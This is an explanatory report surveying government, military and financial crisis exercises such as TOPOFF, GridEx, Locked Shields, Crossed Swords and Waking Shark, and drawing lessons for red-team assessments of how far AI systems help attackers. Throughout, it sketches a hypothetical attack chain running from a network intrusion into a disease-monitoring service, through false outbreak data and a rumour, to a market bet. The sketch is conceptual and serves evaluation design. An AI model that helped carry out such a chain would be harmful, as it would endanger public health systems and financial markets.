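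Most of these conditions made the response look better than it would have been, so the failures that still occurred are more believable. Similar distortions could affect an AI assessment, but they would make the attackers look better. Players would know from the start that a chain from a network intrusion to a market bet is possible and which domains it needs, whereas real attackers would have to discover this. If all the groups know it, the comparison between them is still fair, but their results don't show how likely a real group would be to succeed.

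The short duration is harder to deal with. A rumour about the disease-monitoring service might take weeks to affect share prices. In a two-day exercise, the control cell would have to decide whether the rumour had worked, so its effect would be an assumption of the exercise rather than a result.

### Problems that came back

After TOPOFF 3, participants complained that the same issues had come up in earlier exercises. One was confusion over the Homeland Security Advisory System, a colour-coded scale of the terrorist threat. In TOPOFF 2, officials raised the level to red for the first time, and agencies did not know what protective measures other agencies would take. The after-action reports on TOPOFF 3 and TOPOFF 4 described much the same confusion. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General, problems from TOPOFF 3 also recurred a few months later in the response to Hurricane Katrina.

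Before 2007 the organisers had no procedure to ensure that anyone acted on the findings. Agencies made their own plans for improvement, but no department could give orders to another, so problems that involved several departments stayed unresolved. FEMA introduced a tracking system in 2007. By March 2009 the system still contained no updates on the corrective actions from TOPOFF 4, and DHS had not released that exercise's after-action report.

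AI developers could easily repeat this mistake, since they organise many of their safeguards by domain. If a model helps attackers turn a network intrusion into a believable health scare, the cyber team and the biology team may each think the problem belongs to the other. Before the exercise, the developer would need to name someone who is responsible for findings at each handoff and has authority over both teams.

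Even a good system for tracking corrective actions can mislead. *Emergency Preparedness* (2014), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the follow-up to the national exercises of 2010 and 2011. Five departments reported that they had closed 98 of 104 corrective actions from the first exercise and 73 of 75 from the second, but the auditors could not always tell whether "closed" meant that a department had fixed the problem or had dropped it for another reason. AI assessors have a better check. After a developer changes a safeguard, they can give new players the same handoff and see whether the AI system still helps them through it.

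### The National Level Exercises

After Katrina, Congress required a national exercise at least every two years and widened the focus from top officials to the whole country. The series became the National Level Exercises in 2009, was called the Capstone Exercises for some years, and returned to the earlier name in 2018. The scenarios now alternate between adversaries and natural disasters, though the 2024 exercise included both. A hurricane damaged Honolulu's harbour, and cyberattacks in Guam made the resulting supply problems worse. This is closer to an attack chain than TOPOFF's parallel attacks, because one event increased the effect of the other. FEMA describes a useful way to evaluate such combined exercises: the planners of each activity set their own objectives, and national evaluators then align these with four shared objectives.

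National Level Exercise 2026 began in April and runs into 2027. In the scenario, a transnational terrorist organisation helps carry out cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure, and the players coordinate the response to the consequences. The players include the state of Colorado, federal agencies and the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned electricity companies. The Congressional Research Service lists objectives for good cybersecurity practice, coordination, resources, information sharing and messages to the public, but none about how the terrorists acquired the skills for such an attack.

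The results of recent National Level Exercises are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether these exercises have overcome TOPOFF's problems. Officials also restricted the full TOPOFF reports because they might contain sensitive information. But seven months after TOPOFF 2, the government published a 14-page summary of the exercise that included the main failures. A developer could publish a similar summary after a joint exercise on an AI system.

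### Reversing the design

The summary of TOPOFF 2 describes the exercise as a baseline with which later ones could be "rigorously compared". But the organisers changed the cities, the scenario and the national response plan before TOPOFF 3, so a better performance in 2005 would not have shown that the country had improved. Each exercise ran once, and nobody repeated an attack with different responders.

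An AI assessment has to repeat the exercise, because groups with and without the AI system must face the same target under the same rules, preferably with several groups of each kind. Organisers could hardly do this at full scale, since TOPOFF 3 alone cost its federal sponsor about $21 million. Live defenders also learn, so the monitoring service's staff would recognise the second group's false data after seeing the first group's.

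The simplest solution is to shrink the defence to a few epidemiologists who don't know which group had the AI system. They could follow the same written procedures every time to judge whether each set of false data would have fooled them. This would allow a fair comparison of the attackers, but it would lose most of the realism that made TOPOFF valuable, including the overloaded phones and the arguments over authority.

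A large response exercise could follow. If the attackers had produced a convincing false outbreak with the AI system's help, the organisers could use a harmless version as an inject and find out whether a real agency would notice. The planners of a National Level Exercise would then have some evidence that the attack in their script was possible.

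## What do exercises that attack networks and physical infrastructure show?

Electricity companies, governments and armed forces regularly simulate attacks on the networks that support power grids, food supplies and military systems. In GridEx and Cyber Storm, two large North American exercises, the organisers script an attack and watch how the players respond. In Locked Shields, an annual NATO contest, a live red team attacks networks that national teams defend. Because good defenders can stop the attack, Locked Shields is the best model of the three for testing an AI system. Its organiser also holds Crossed Swords, in which the players attack. In November 2026, the players built and used AI agents with OpenAI's help, but press reports give no measurements of how much the agents contributed.

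| Exercise | Participants | Who attacks | How organisers judge the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx VIII (November 2025) | More than 370 organisations | Nobody: planners script the attack | Observations and recommendations |
| Cyber Storm IX (April 2024) | More than 2,200 people | Nobody: planners script the attack | Observations, questionnaires and debriefings |
| Locked Shields 2026 | More than 4,000 people, with 16 defending teams | A live red team | Scores and a ranking |

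### Scripted attacks on electricity and food

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, has held the GridEx exercise every other year since November 2011, according to SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page*. The eighth edition took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, with a tabletop exercise for executives the next day. APPA (2025), the association of US public power utilities, reports that 48% more organisations took part than in 2023. More than 28,000 people participated, according to *Modernize Energy Grid Security with These 5 Takeaways from GridEx VIII* (2026), a blog post by SkySafe, which sells drone detection.

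In the GridEx VIII scenario, a hostile state uses malware and physical attacks on substations against a grid already strained by wildfires and a heatwave, and communications fail. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) also mentions a sporting event, drones and military threats.

Each organisation plays its own version of these exercises. Figuli (2025), in *GridEx VIII Update*, describes how PJM, a US grid operator, prepared the companies in its area. Preparation began in late May. Each company chose to play on a simulator or as a tabletop exercise, and developed one to three injects relevant to its own operations. PJM's planners discussed the injects with each company over the summer and froze them on 30 September, seven weeks before play.

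An AI assessment could copy the freeze, because it stops organisers from adjusting the problem once they have seen how a group is doing. The tailored injects would be harder to reuse. A company that helps write its own problem will get a relevant one, but perhaps also one it can manage. Nobody can fairly compare its performance with that of a company facing different events.

GridEx has also become easier to join. Graham (2025), in *GridEx VIII*, describes GridEx-in-a-Box, a reduced version for small utilities with two short scenarios, one on physical security and one on cyber security. This is sensible for a company with few staff, and the exercise can count towards the regular tests of response plans that regulators require. But it separates the two domains that the full exercise combines. Organisers of a joint AI exercise would also be tempted to separate domains when short of money, and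 would then be unable to test the handoffs between them.

A prominent topic in NERC's March 2026 report on GridEx VIII is drones, which threatened grid equipment in one scenario, including some at a nuclear power station. Players complained that different government agencies gave different guidance on which detection technology they could legally use. Regulators treat drones like any other aircraft, so utilities usually wait until a drone is on the ground before acting, which a NERC vice-president told Utility Dive is "often too late". NERC asked the US and Canadian governments to identify technology that utilities may use and to clarify what support they can expect.

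Like the confusion over disaster declarations in TOPOFF, this problem is about permission, and it emerged because hundreds of companies had to think through the same situation. The exercise is much weaker evidence about the attackers, because the planners put both the drones and the damage into the scenario. SkySafe nonetheless writes that it showed drones can be used to coordinate attacks on infrastructure.

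CISA used a similar design for Cyber Storm IX. Players from more than 200 organisations spent three days responding from their usual workplaces, while a control cell ran the exercise from CISA's headquarters. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) describes a fictional group, the NS9 Snakes, that exploited badly configured cloud services (computing rented from outside providers). The attack mainly hit food and agriculture. The players included lawyers, press officers and customer-care staff as well as technicians, and they had to respond to simulated news and social media that the organisers kept updating.

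CISA reports eight findings, among them that many players were surprised by how little their cloud provider could see of their data during an attack. Organisations also struggled to link their technical response to their business response, and the federal plans for coordinating during a major incident were not well understood. Established relationships between people mattered even in such an automated field.

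The difficulty in linking technical and business work is another case of competent specialists failing to pass on information that others can use. For example, a technician may know which servers are down, while a manager needs to know whether to stop deliveries. CISA drew its findings from observers' notes, questionnaires and debriefings, and partly from what it learned while planning the exercise. These methods are good for finding weak procedures, but they provide no common measure for comparing two groups. CISA planned the next edition, Cyber Storm X, for autumn 2026 with 2,000 participants, according to HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*.

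### A live red team and a single score

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training institution in Tallinn, has organised the Locked Shields cyber exercise since 2010. In 2026 its participants again came from 41 nations. Almost 5,000 people were involved, including organisers and industrial partners (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 2026). The defenders work in multinational "blue teams" whose members come from the armed forces, government and private companies, a CCDCOE representative said in *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026).

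In Locked Shields, the red team tries to break into the blue teams' systems in real time. LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO’s Locked Shields 2026* (2026), from a telecoms company with staff on the winning team, lists energy grids, air defence, electronic voting and national IT systems among the targets. NATO CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) mentions that the blue teams also handle legal assessment, communication, disinformation, forensics (working out what an attacker did) and national decisions under pressure.

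To rank the teams, the organisers have to convert all this work into points on one scale. A team might gain points for every hour its power grid keeps running and lose some whenever the red team gets into a server. A lawyer might mark the team's legal advice, and a journalist might mark its press statement. The organisers then decide how much each part counts. If legal advice carried only a twentieth of the points, a team could neglect it and still win, so the weights determine what the teams practise.

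This design is much better than TOPOFF's single runs for comparing groups, because sixteen teams face the same contest at the same time. The organisers can tell which teams defended better, but they can't easily tell why. Singapore was in one of the three highest-scoring teams in 2025, with Germany, and in the winning team in 2026, with Latvia. The team's total score doesn't show how much Singapore contributed in either year. It also wouldn't show how much an AI tool contributed, unless similar teams competed without the tool.

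The CCDCOE uses the score partly to motivate the teams and puts cooperation between countries above winning. For those purposes, letting a strong result on one task make up for a weak one on another does little harm. In an attack chain, however, success at one step can't make up for failure at the next.

Suppose that attackers without an AI system have a 90% chance of success at each of two handoffs and a 10% chance at a third. The average is 63%, but if the handoffs are independent, the chance of completing all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. If an AI system raises the chance at the third handoff to 60%, the average rises only to 80%, while the chance of completing all three rises sixfold, to about 49%.

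A composite score like that of Locked Shields would therefore be a poor main result for a multi-domain AI test. Assessors would do better to report each handoff separately. Specialists from several domains could still mark the same piece of work, as long as it had to reach a minimum standard in every domain. Simply adding up their points would hide a failure in one domain. In the fictional attack on a disease-monitoring service, for example, perfectly formatted false outbreak data would be useless if an epidemiologist could see that the outbreak was medically impossible.

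As with TOPOFF, the organisers of an AI test would have to compare attackers instead of defenders. Virtual networks make this fairly easy because the organisers can restore the same network for each new group.

### AI agents in Crossed Swords

Crossed Swords is closer to what an AI assessment needs, because the CCDCOE designed it to train people in offensive as well as defensive operations. Dall and Hladky (2025), in *Exercise Crossed Swords*, describe the 2025 edition, which they directed. About 240 participants from 40 nations worked under two cyber headquarters, which had to combine network operations with legal advice, information operations and special forces. Special forces and cyber operators planning an operation together may each need something from the other in a usable form, which is probably the nearest thing to a handoff between attackers in any of these exercises.

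The 2025 edition also included a small AI experiment. The organisers installed openly available language models on their own server, which had limited computing power. They gave the models the scenario, background on the fictional countries and NATO's planning manuals. The players first planned without the models and then with them. Dall and Hladky report that the models produced in seconds what would have taken people several hours to compile. Users needed expertise to ask for the right thing and to spot errors and gaps in the answers.

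Dall and Hladky give no scores, so speed is the only benefit that sounds measured, and faster planning isn't necessarily better planning. The players had also worked through the scenario once before using the models, so any improvement in their plans could have come from practice. A comparison group would have avoided this problem.

The next edition used much stronger AI. It ran from 2 to 6 November 2026 with more than 250 participants, according to *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026). *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as joint training in cyber operations and kinetic operations, which use physical force. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the operators built and deployed AI agents with help from OpenAI.

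The fullest description of the exercise is in Suciu (2026), *Учения у границ России*, a Russian translation of an article in *The National Interest*. Participants built, used and evaluated agents for cyber operations, and humans stayed in control of the agents throughout. They worked in a local computing environment and with Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for offering its cybersecurity models to vetted defenders. This was the first time the exercise used Daybreak.

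Suciu says that the participants evaluated the agents, but the article gives no results, such as a success rate, a comparison with operators working without agents or a count of how often a human had to correct an agent. It also doesn't mention agents helping cyber operators and special forces use each other's work, which would be the most interesting result for a multi-domain test. The one large figure in the coverage, from OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, is that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a month. That figure refers to use outside the exercise, in the company's work on protecting NATO's networks.

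Crossed Swords 2026 showed that military operators can fit AI agents into a large offensive exercise, but not how much the agents helped. The CCDCOE could estimate this in a future edition by giving agents to one of two similar headquarters and having judges score both without knowing which one had the agents. Ranges built to test AI agents alone can measure technical skill more precisely, but they leave out the soldiers, lawyers and planners who would use the agents' results.

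### From the network to the physical world

An intrusion into an electricity company matters mainly because it may cause a blackout. Exercise organisers can link the intrusion to the blackout with a script, a simulation or real control equipment, and this choice determines how much the exercise reveals about the attack.

Cyber Storm is scripted and never touches live systems. In Cyber Storm IX, the scripted intrusion slowed the movement of food from factories to shops and stopped payments at grocery retailers, and media reports of the delays then confused the public. A script lets organisers easily add effects in any domain and give every player the same ones, but they have to assume that the intrusion would cause those effects. A real warehouse might have switched to paper records within an hour or stayed closed for a week.

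GridEx adds simulation for some players. PJM scheduled a simulation snapshot for early September, apparently to set the grid conditions from which the simulators would start. A simulator can calculate how a grid behaves after it loses a substation, including effects that no planner thought of. In GridEx, though, the substation fails because planners scripted the failure as an inject. The step from malware to broken equipment, which connects computer security to electrical engineering, is therefore scripted rather than simulated.

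In Locked Shields the attackers have to take that step themselves, at least against a virtual power grid. The exercise's main weakness is that the virtual grid contains only what its builders put in. An attack may succeed because the builders left out an old manual switch or an engineer who would have gone to look at the transformer, or fail because they left out a fault that real equipment has.

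Real control equipment removes much of this doubt, because a device either carries out the attacker's command or doesn't. Full-scale exercises can use such equipment. *Does practice make perfect?*, a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, describes full-scale power system exercises in which cyber teams and power operations teams must detect attacks and restore the system together. Pressure reveals gaps in how people carry out even well-made plans. But a test site has far fewer devices than a national grid, and no hospitals depend on it for electricity. Safety rules also limit what attackers may do to expensive machines, so an attack that fails at a test site might have succeeded without those rules.

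A joint exercise on the disease-monitoring service would probably have to mix these methods. The organisers could build a working copy of the service's network, and the attackers would have to break in and change the data themselves. For the rumour and the market bet, the organisers would still rely on a model or a panel of judges to determine the results. The assessors would see any help the AI system gave with the intrusion, but if it seemed to help with the rumour, they would also need to ask whether a different panel would have agreed.

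## What do financial-sector crisis exercises show?

Banks, exchanges and regulators regularly rehearse how a technical failure could turn into a financial crisis. The best-known series are the Hamilton exercises, which the US Treasury runs with industry; Quantum Dawn, for the US securities industry; and Waking Shark in the UK, which larger simulations have since replaced. These exercises are the nearest precedent for the last stage of a multi-domain attack chain, where an intrusion or a rumour moves markets. But their organisers script the intrusion and usually much of the panic. In CBEST and TIBER-EU, a British and an EU testing programme, red teams attack banks' live systems but must stop before they affect a market.

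| Series | Organisers | Recent edition or successor | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | US Treasury and industry bodies | Few public details | Various cyberattacks on the financial sector |
| Quantum Dawn | SIFMA, a trade association | Quantum Dawn VIII, November 2025 | Hurricane, cut cable, ransomware at a clearing house |
| Waking Shark | UK authorities and industry | Sector simulation, October 2026 | Disruption at a global cloud provider |

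### Waking Shark and its successors

About 220 people attended Waking Shark II, a cyber exercise held in London on 12 November 2013. They came from fourteen firms, six market infrastructure providers, the financial authorities and government agencies, according to Keeling's *Waking Shark II Desktop Cyber Exercise Report to participants*. In the scenario, a hostile state attacked the UK's wholesale markets, where financial institutions deal with each other. The organisers compressed three days of events into four hours and set the last day on a "triple witching", when three kinds of stock contract expire at once.

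Some injects were purely technical, such as unresponsive websites and wiped computers. In others, technical faults caused financial problems. Faulty price files made it hard for firms to calculate their overnight risk and the collateral they owed. Problems at central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers, left firms short of cash.

The players found that no single body coordinated the industry's communication with the public. Some firms with two regulators didn't know that they had to notify both. Nobody reported the attack to the police, but Keeling explains that no police were in the room, which may explain the omission better than any failing by the firms. The organisers collected the findings through electronic votes and feedback forms. Participants said that the size of the audience, and possibly the presence of the authorities, stifled discussion. This is plausible,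 since a bank has little reason to describe its weaknesses in front of its supervisor and competitors. The presence of an AI developer's staff could similarly inhibit a red team that has to report how much the developer's model helped.

The UK has continued with bigger scenarios. In a 2018 exercise, 29 firms and infrastructure providers dealt with a long outage at one of the world's most important banks, according to Data Protection Report's *Bank of England cyber resilience exercise* (2019). The Bank of England concluded that firms had implemented the recommendations from the previous exercise. SIMEX 22 lasted two days and involved 50 regulated firms, according to QA Financial's *UK market organises major op resilience exercise*. In SIMEX 24, players had to shut down and restart the entire sector after an infrastructure failure. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) announces the exercise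 but gives no findings, so outsiders can still learn more from the 2013 exercise than from this one. The latest simulation, in October 2026, concerned a global cloud provider. The scenarios have moved from attacks on individual firms towards failures of systems shared by all firms.

### Quantum Dawn

SIFMA, which represents US broker-dealers, investment banks and asset managers, has run the Quantum Dawn exercises roughly every two years since 2011. Their format has varied widely. In the 2015 scenario, attacks disrupted share trading without forcing the markets to close, and then overnight settlement failed at a clearing house. In 2017, technical staff spent one day defending networks on a cyber range (an isolated network for practising attack and defence), and a second day covered crisis communication.

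About 1,000 people from public agencies and more than 100 financial institutions took part in the Quantum Dawn VIII exercise in November 2025. In the scenario SIFMA (2026) describes, a hurricane floods data centres in New Jersey, someone cuts a transatlantic cable, and ransomware hits ACME Clearing, a fictional clearing house. A state then claims responsibility on social media for cutting the cable and for the ransomware. ACME disconnects itself to avoid infecting others, and the company that runs the main US settlement system also disconnects it.

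The participants found the cable cut the hardest part. Only 35% reported having credentials for essential staff, who might need to enter a disaster area when remote work fails. They also needed better procedures for reconnecting to a supplier after an attack. Reconnection is a handoff between defenders, because a technician has to give a risk manager at another company, who can't inspect the system, enough evidence that it is clean.

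In live polls, nearly two-thirds of participants said they were highly confident that their organisation could respond to several crises at once. The polls are evidence of the industry's confidence, but much weaker evidence of its ability. Estimates of uplift by participants in Anthropic's planning tests have the same weakness.

### The Hamilton series and Sheltered Harbor

The Hamilton exercises are one-day tabletops that the Treasury develops with law enforcement and two industry bodies. One of these is FS-ISAC, which financial firms use to share information about threats. According to FS-ISAC's *Exercises*, both government and businesses take part so that they can coordinate better afterwards. One exercise dealt with the collapse of the banking system after a cyberattack. The Treasury briefed federal and state regulators on the results, but an official declined to give FedScoop further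 details. Banks may speak more freely in private than they did at Waking Shark II. American Banker's *Wall Street banks quietly test cyber defenses at Treasury's direction* reports that, as tensions rose over Ukraine, some of the largest banks role-played with the Treasury and shared information they would once have closely guarded.

The series' best-known result is Sheltered Harbor, a non-profit organisation that sets standards for emergency copies of customer data. Each bank stores encrypted account records in a standard format, in a vault cut off from its other systems. If an attack destroys the bank's systems and ordinary backups, another institution can load the records and give customers access to their money. By June 2025 the scheme covered about 72% of US deposit accounts, according to Sheltered Harbor's *Norges Overview Deck* (2025).

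Accounts of this scheme's origin emphasise different exercises. Sheltered Harbor traces the idea to 2015 and to a Hamilton exercise modelled on the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, in which backups failed too. The players concluded that disabling even one institution could damage public confidence in the whole system. ABA Banking Journal's *FS-ISAC Announces New Cyber Resilience Initiative* (2016) records that FS-ISAC unveiled the scheme on 22 November 2016. But in American Banker's *A Customer Data Bunker that Could Survive Catastrophe*, published around the launch, the founders point especially to Treasury-led exercises held "this summer", which simulated a banking collapse. That doesn't fit an origin in 2015, unless later exercises revived an earlier idea.

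Both accounts credit Treasury-led exercises, and the people involved were in a position to know, so the link is probably real. But both accounts come from the scheme's own side, and they disagree about the date. It is also hard to say how much the exercises added, because Sony's experience was public, ransomware was spreading, and American Banker notes that regulators had already become stricter about backups. An AI developer that wants to show that a joint exercise led to a new safeguard should publish a dated finding before announcing the safeguard.

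Sheltered Harbor's chief executive told ABA Banking Journal that its purpose was to make sure the public "can retain confidence in the system if a bad thing happens". It does nothing to keep attackers out. The exercise had apparently persuaded banks that the damage from an attack depends heavily on what customers believe about it.

### How a technical failure becomes a crisis

Confidence matters so much in banking because withdrawals by worried customers can weaken a sound bank. Suppose a bank holds £100 million in deposits, keeps £20 million in cash and has lent out the rest. A network failure hides customers' balances for a day, and a rumour spreads that the money is gone. If customers withdraw £15 million, the bank pays them and the rumour fades. If they withdraw £25 million, the bank has to borrow or sell loans quickly, perhaps at a loss, which gives customers who ignored the rumour a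 good reason to leave too.

Professionals can make a financial crisis worse even when they act sensibly. For example, a counterparty may hold back a payment until it knows that the bank is safe, a clearing house may ask for more collateral, and an exchange may halt trading. In Quantum Dawn VIII, disconnecting ACME protected other firms from the malware but also interrupted the clearing they relied on. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) summarises the Bank of England's test, including its message that firms should consider how their responses to a disruption may affect financial stability. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) adds that severe cyber incidents could weaken confidence, especially if people can't judge their scale at the time.

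Exercise organisers have mostly treated confidence as part of the script. In Waking Shark II they decided that firms would run short of cash, but some players still saw no threat to the whole system. Participants asked for longer outages, more pressure on funding, and a way for organisers to increase the stress during play. They also expected a real attack to hit ordinary customers' accounts and attract far more media attention. In the example of the £100 million bank, assuming withdrawals of £15 million rules out a crisis and assuming £25 million guarantees one, so organisers learn nothing about the rumour from either assumption.

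In another type of exercise, the organisers assume an initial shock, and the participants' reactions determine how the market moves afterwards. The Bank of England (2024) ran what it calls the world's first system-wide exploratory scenario to study how banks and other financial firms behave after a market shock and how their behaviour can amplify it. It launched a second in December 2025, on private markets. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches system-wide exploratory scenario exercise focussing on private markets* (2025) explains that this one has two rounds so that the organisers can account for how firms' actions interact. For instance, if many firms plan to sell the same asset in the first round, the organisers can lower its price before the second.

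This method would suit the last handoff in the fictional attack on a disease-monitoring service, where the attackers need to forecast how prices will react to their rumour. The attackers could write down which prices they expect to move, in which direction and by how much. A panel of traders and risk managers would then receive the rumour among ordinary news and react in two rounds. The organisers could check the attackers' forecasts against the panel's prices, and compare the results of attackers who used the AI system with those of attackers who did not.

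The panel would know it was in an exercise, though, and people in a crisis exercise expect a crisis, so they might sell on any odd piece of news. The organisers would therefore need other panels that receive the same news without the rumour, to see how much prices move anyway. Even then, the panel would consist of professionals, so the organisers could learn little from their reactions about whether ordinary savers would queue outside a bank.

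### AI in the exercises of 2025 and 2026

Financial exercises have only recently begun to include attackers who use AI. AI was a theme of Quantum Dawn VIII and the subject of a panel discussion there, but none of the exercise's four main events depended on it. FS-ISAC's two-day Steel Resolve exercise in July 2026 concerned a hidden compromise in the hardware supply chain, according to FS-ISAC's *Steel Resolve Exercise*.

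The Bank of England has the most concrete plans. In December 2026, it intends to hold an exercise on how the financial authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI (the most capable models). Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will also include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test of how firms cope with cyberattacks and other disruption. In a survey by the Bank and another regulator, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber capabilities of these models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

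Both plans concern how authorities and firms respond, so the organisers will presumably have to decide what the AI can do, as in the government exercises with a scripted AI. The emphasis on simultaneous incidents is still sensible, because an attacker who can automate an intrusion may be able to attack ten banks as easily as one. A rescue plan that relies on another bank taking over a failed bank's customers also works less well when both are in trouble.

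### Attacks on live bank systems

The Bank of England planned simulated attacks on financial firms as a follow-up to Waking Shark II, according to ITPro's *Bank of England to simulate cyber attacks to test threat response*. CBEST became its framework for these attacks, and TIBER-EU is the European Union's counterpart. In both frameworks, threat-intelligence specialists first study who might want to attack a particular bank, why, and how. A red team then imitates those attackers on the bank's live systems, usually without the defending staff knowing.

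Tests like these show whether a red team can actually get in, which a tabletop can't. They would also allow AI systems to be tested against real defenders, which has been missing from some AI testing. By July 2026 leading models had completed both of the UK AI Security Institute's harder cyber-range tests, which simulate attacks on small company networks, but the Bank of England points out that nobody was defending those networks. Comparing red teams of similar skill, with and without an AI system, could measure the uplift from AI against a defended bank, as long as the defenders hadn't learned from the first attack.

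But a live test has to end before it harms anyone. The red team may show that it could have stopped payments, but it can't stop them or start a rumour among customers to see how the share price reacts. CBEST therefore ends roughly where Waking Shark begins, and neither shows whether the attackers could use their access to affect the market.

An AI assessment would clearly benefit in one respect from having one group write the threat profile and another carry out the attack. A red team that chooses its own scenario may pick one that suits its skills, and a developer may prefer one that its model handles badly. An independent profile would prevent both.

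Threat intelligence mostly describes attackers who already exist. Yong argues in *When machines attack* (2026) that frontier models reduce the expertise, time and resources that a sophisticated attack requires. A profile based on last year's attacks could therefore leave out the groups that a new model has made dangerous. The profile writers would have to include some groups that have the motive but not yet the skill.

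A detailed profile could also give the red team some of the help that the AI system is being tested on. When CBEST's specialists give the red team a plausible route into a bank, they save it time on work that has little to do with the quality of the bank's defences. In a multi-domain assessment, a profile that set out the whole route would show the attackers how to connect the domains. The profile should therefore specify who the attackers are, what they want and what resources they have, and leave them to find the route, with or without the AI system's help.

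## What do NATO and EU exercises on hybrid threats show?

A hybrid threat is a coordinated combination of hostile actions, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, sabotage and economic pressure, often kept below the threshold of an armed attack. The Weatherhead Center's *The New Battlefield* explains that a state can weaken its opponents this way without escalating, whereas an armed attack would trigger defined legal responses.

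NATO and the EU regularly rehearse for hybrid campaigns. The players receive reports of separate events and have to work out whether a single opponent is behind them. The organisers know the answer, so they could score the players, but the public documents don't describe any scoring. A 2026 simulation in Bydgoszcz, Poland, also had live attackers, who used AI to write propaganda about crises the organisers had supplied.

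### The NATO and EU series

NATO's crisis management exercises (CMX) are for the people who would advise on and make decisions in a crisis. CMX25, in March 2025, was the 24th since 1992. According to NATO, civilian and military staff took part from national capitals, NATO headquarters and the two strategic commands. No forces moved, and journalists had no access. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence (2025) describes a scenario of hybrid and military threats that also tested national plans. In Hungary, the exercise was part of crisis management across the whole government, according to the Hungarian Ministry of Defence's *Coordinated National and Alliance Cooperation at the NATO Crisis Management Exercise* (2025). These announcements don't include assessments of how well the participants performed.

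In July 2016 EU and NATO leaders agreed to coordinate their exercises more closely. This led to the parallel and coordinated exercise (PACE), in which each organisation runs its own exercise at about the same time and their staffs exchange information. NATO led the first in 2017. The EU led the next year, with NATO as the guest, according to a senior diplomat quoted by Gros-Verheyde in *A neighbor threatened with stability asks for help… Exercise*.

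The 2018 exercise lasted nearly three weeks and simulated a fast-moving cross-border crisis, according to *EU HYBRID EXERCISE 2018* (2018), a factsheet from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Agence Europe's *Civil military crisis management exercise launched on Monday* lists energy, IT, health, maritime policy and strategic communication among the areas the exercise covered. Few other exercises include as many domains or as many of the officials responsible for them.

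The EU's more recent exercises are called Integrated Resolve. During the 2022 edition, NATO ran a five-day tabletop exercise in parallel, and the two staffs told each other how their organisations make decisions, according to VLAIO's *Hybrid threats*. This exchange was useful groundwork but fell far short of jointly working out who is behind an attack. The 2024 edition simulated a "multilayered crisis", according to the EEAS's *EU Integrated Resolve 2024 Exercise* (2024), and Lokmat Times mentions disinformation and the EU's centre for coordinating emergency aid. The latest edition ran from 19 October to 20 November 2026, with simulated crises inside and outside the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *EU crisis exercise simulates 'hybrid threats' across borders* (2026).

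### The 2017 scenario

The Council of the EU's *Exercise Instructions (EXINST) for the EU PACE17 Parallel and Coordinated Exercise* (2017) describe a scenario in which cyberattacks have been hitting critical infrastructure in many EU countries since August, while fake news on social media claims that the EU is unwilling and unable to cope. One storyline continues the cyberattacks, and another concerns oil shipping companies.

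The players have several suspects. Froterre, a fictional state with advanced cyber capabilities, controls hackers and its national media, and using these proxies makes attacks hard to trace. A terrorist group has only basic cyber skills but is interested in hiring hackers. An anti-globalisation movement spreads propaganda and, according to some intelligence sources, takes money from Froterre. Two hacking groups specialise in military targets and in oil-industry espionage. At the start, the EU doesn't know whether criminals, a state, terrorists or some combination is responsible.

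In principle, that is a good test of inference. But the players received this briefing before play began, and it also cited intelligence reports that linked many of the attacks to Froterre and its allies, and linked the fake news to the attacks. The exercise was also officially about hybrid threats. A player who assumed from the first morning that everything was connected would have been right without analysing anything.

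The organisers linked three exercises by planning to use the results of one in the next. EU defence ministers discussed a cyber crisis at a tabletop exercise in Tallinn on 7 September. The organisers froze the outcome and planned to give it to EU staff as the starting point for their own exercise three weeks later. After six days of play, the staff's results would become new events for NATO's players. An AI assessment could similarly pass one group's finished work to specialists in the next domain. However, the 2017 instructions allowed the organisers to modify the ministers' guidance "if needed". In a test of attackers, such a change would cause the same problem as the controllers' prompting in TOPOFF 2000.

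NATO classified its whole scenario, including the invented news reports, so EU staff could read these reports only in secure rooms during the joint phase. In a real crisis, officials would see the news at the same time as everyone else. The organisers also simulated the member states in this phase, which removed some of the hardest arguments over attribution, because governments have to decide whether the evidence is good enough to accuse another country.

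### Approval and evaluation

Member states' representatives approved the 2017 instructions in a working group before the exercise began. The Council of the EU's *EU Integrated Resolve 2026 (PACE)* (2025) set out the specifications for Integrated Resolve 2026 in November 2025, eleven months before the start of the exercise. The more detailed plan, the Council's *Exercise Instructions (EXINST) EU Integrated Resolve 2026 (EU IR 26)* (2026), went to member states' ambassadors in May 2026, with restricted circulation.

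This process gives many governments a reason to take part, but it probably also makes the scenarios politically safer. A government can object to a story in which its own ministry ignores a warning or its own voters believe the propaganda. Organisers who need agreement also have good reason to reuse what worked last time. Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2018), a German group critical of the military, found the 2017 and 2018 scenarios very similar, so anyone who had played in the first could have recognised the campaign in the second.

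The 2017 evaluation relied largely on the participants. The instructions required each team to send in its first impressions within ten days of the end of the exercise, and the officials running it used these to draft the final report. They didn't invite partner countries or international organisations to observe. The instructions state that the exercise evaluates procedures rather than individuals, and they tell players to focus more on activating the crisis mechanisms than on solving the fictional crisis. Participants can reliably report that a secure phone didn't work, but they are much less able to judge whether they should have spotted the campaign two days earlier, especially if nobody tells them which clues they missed.

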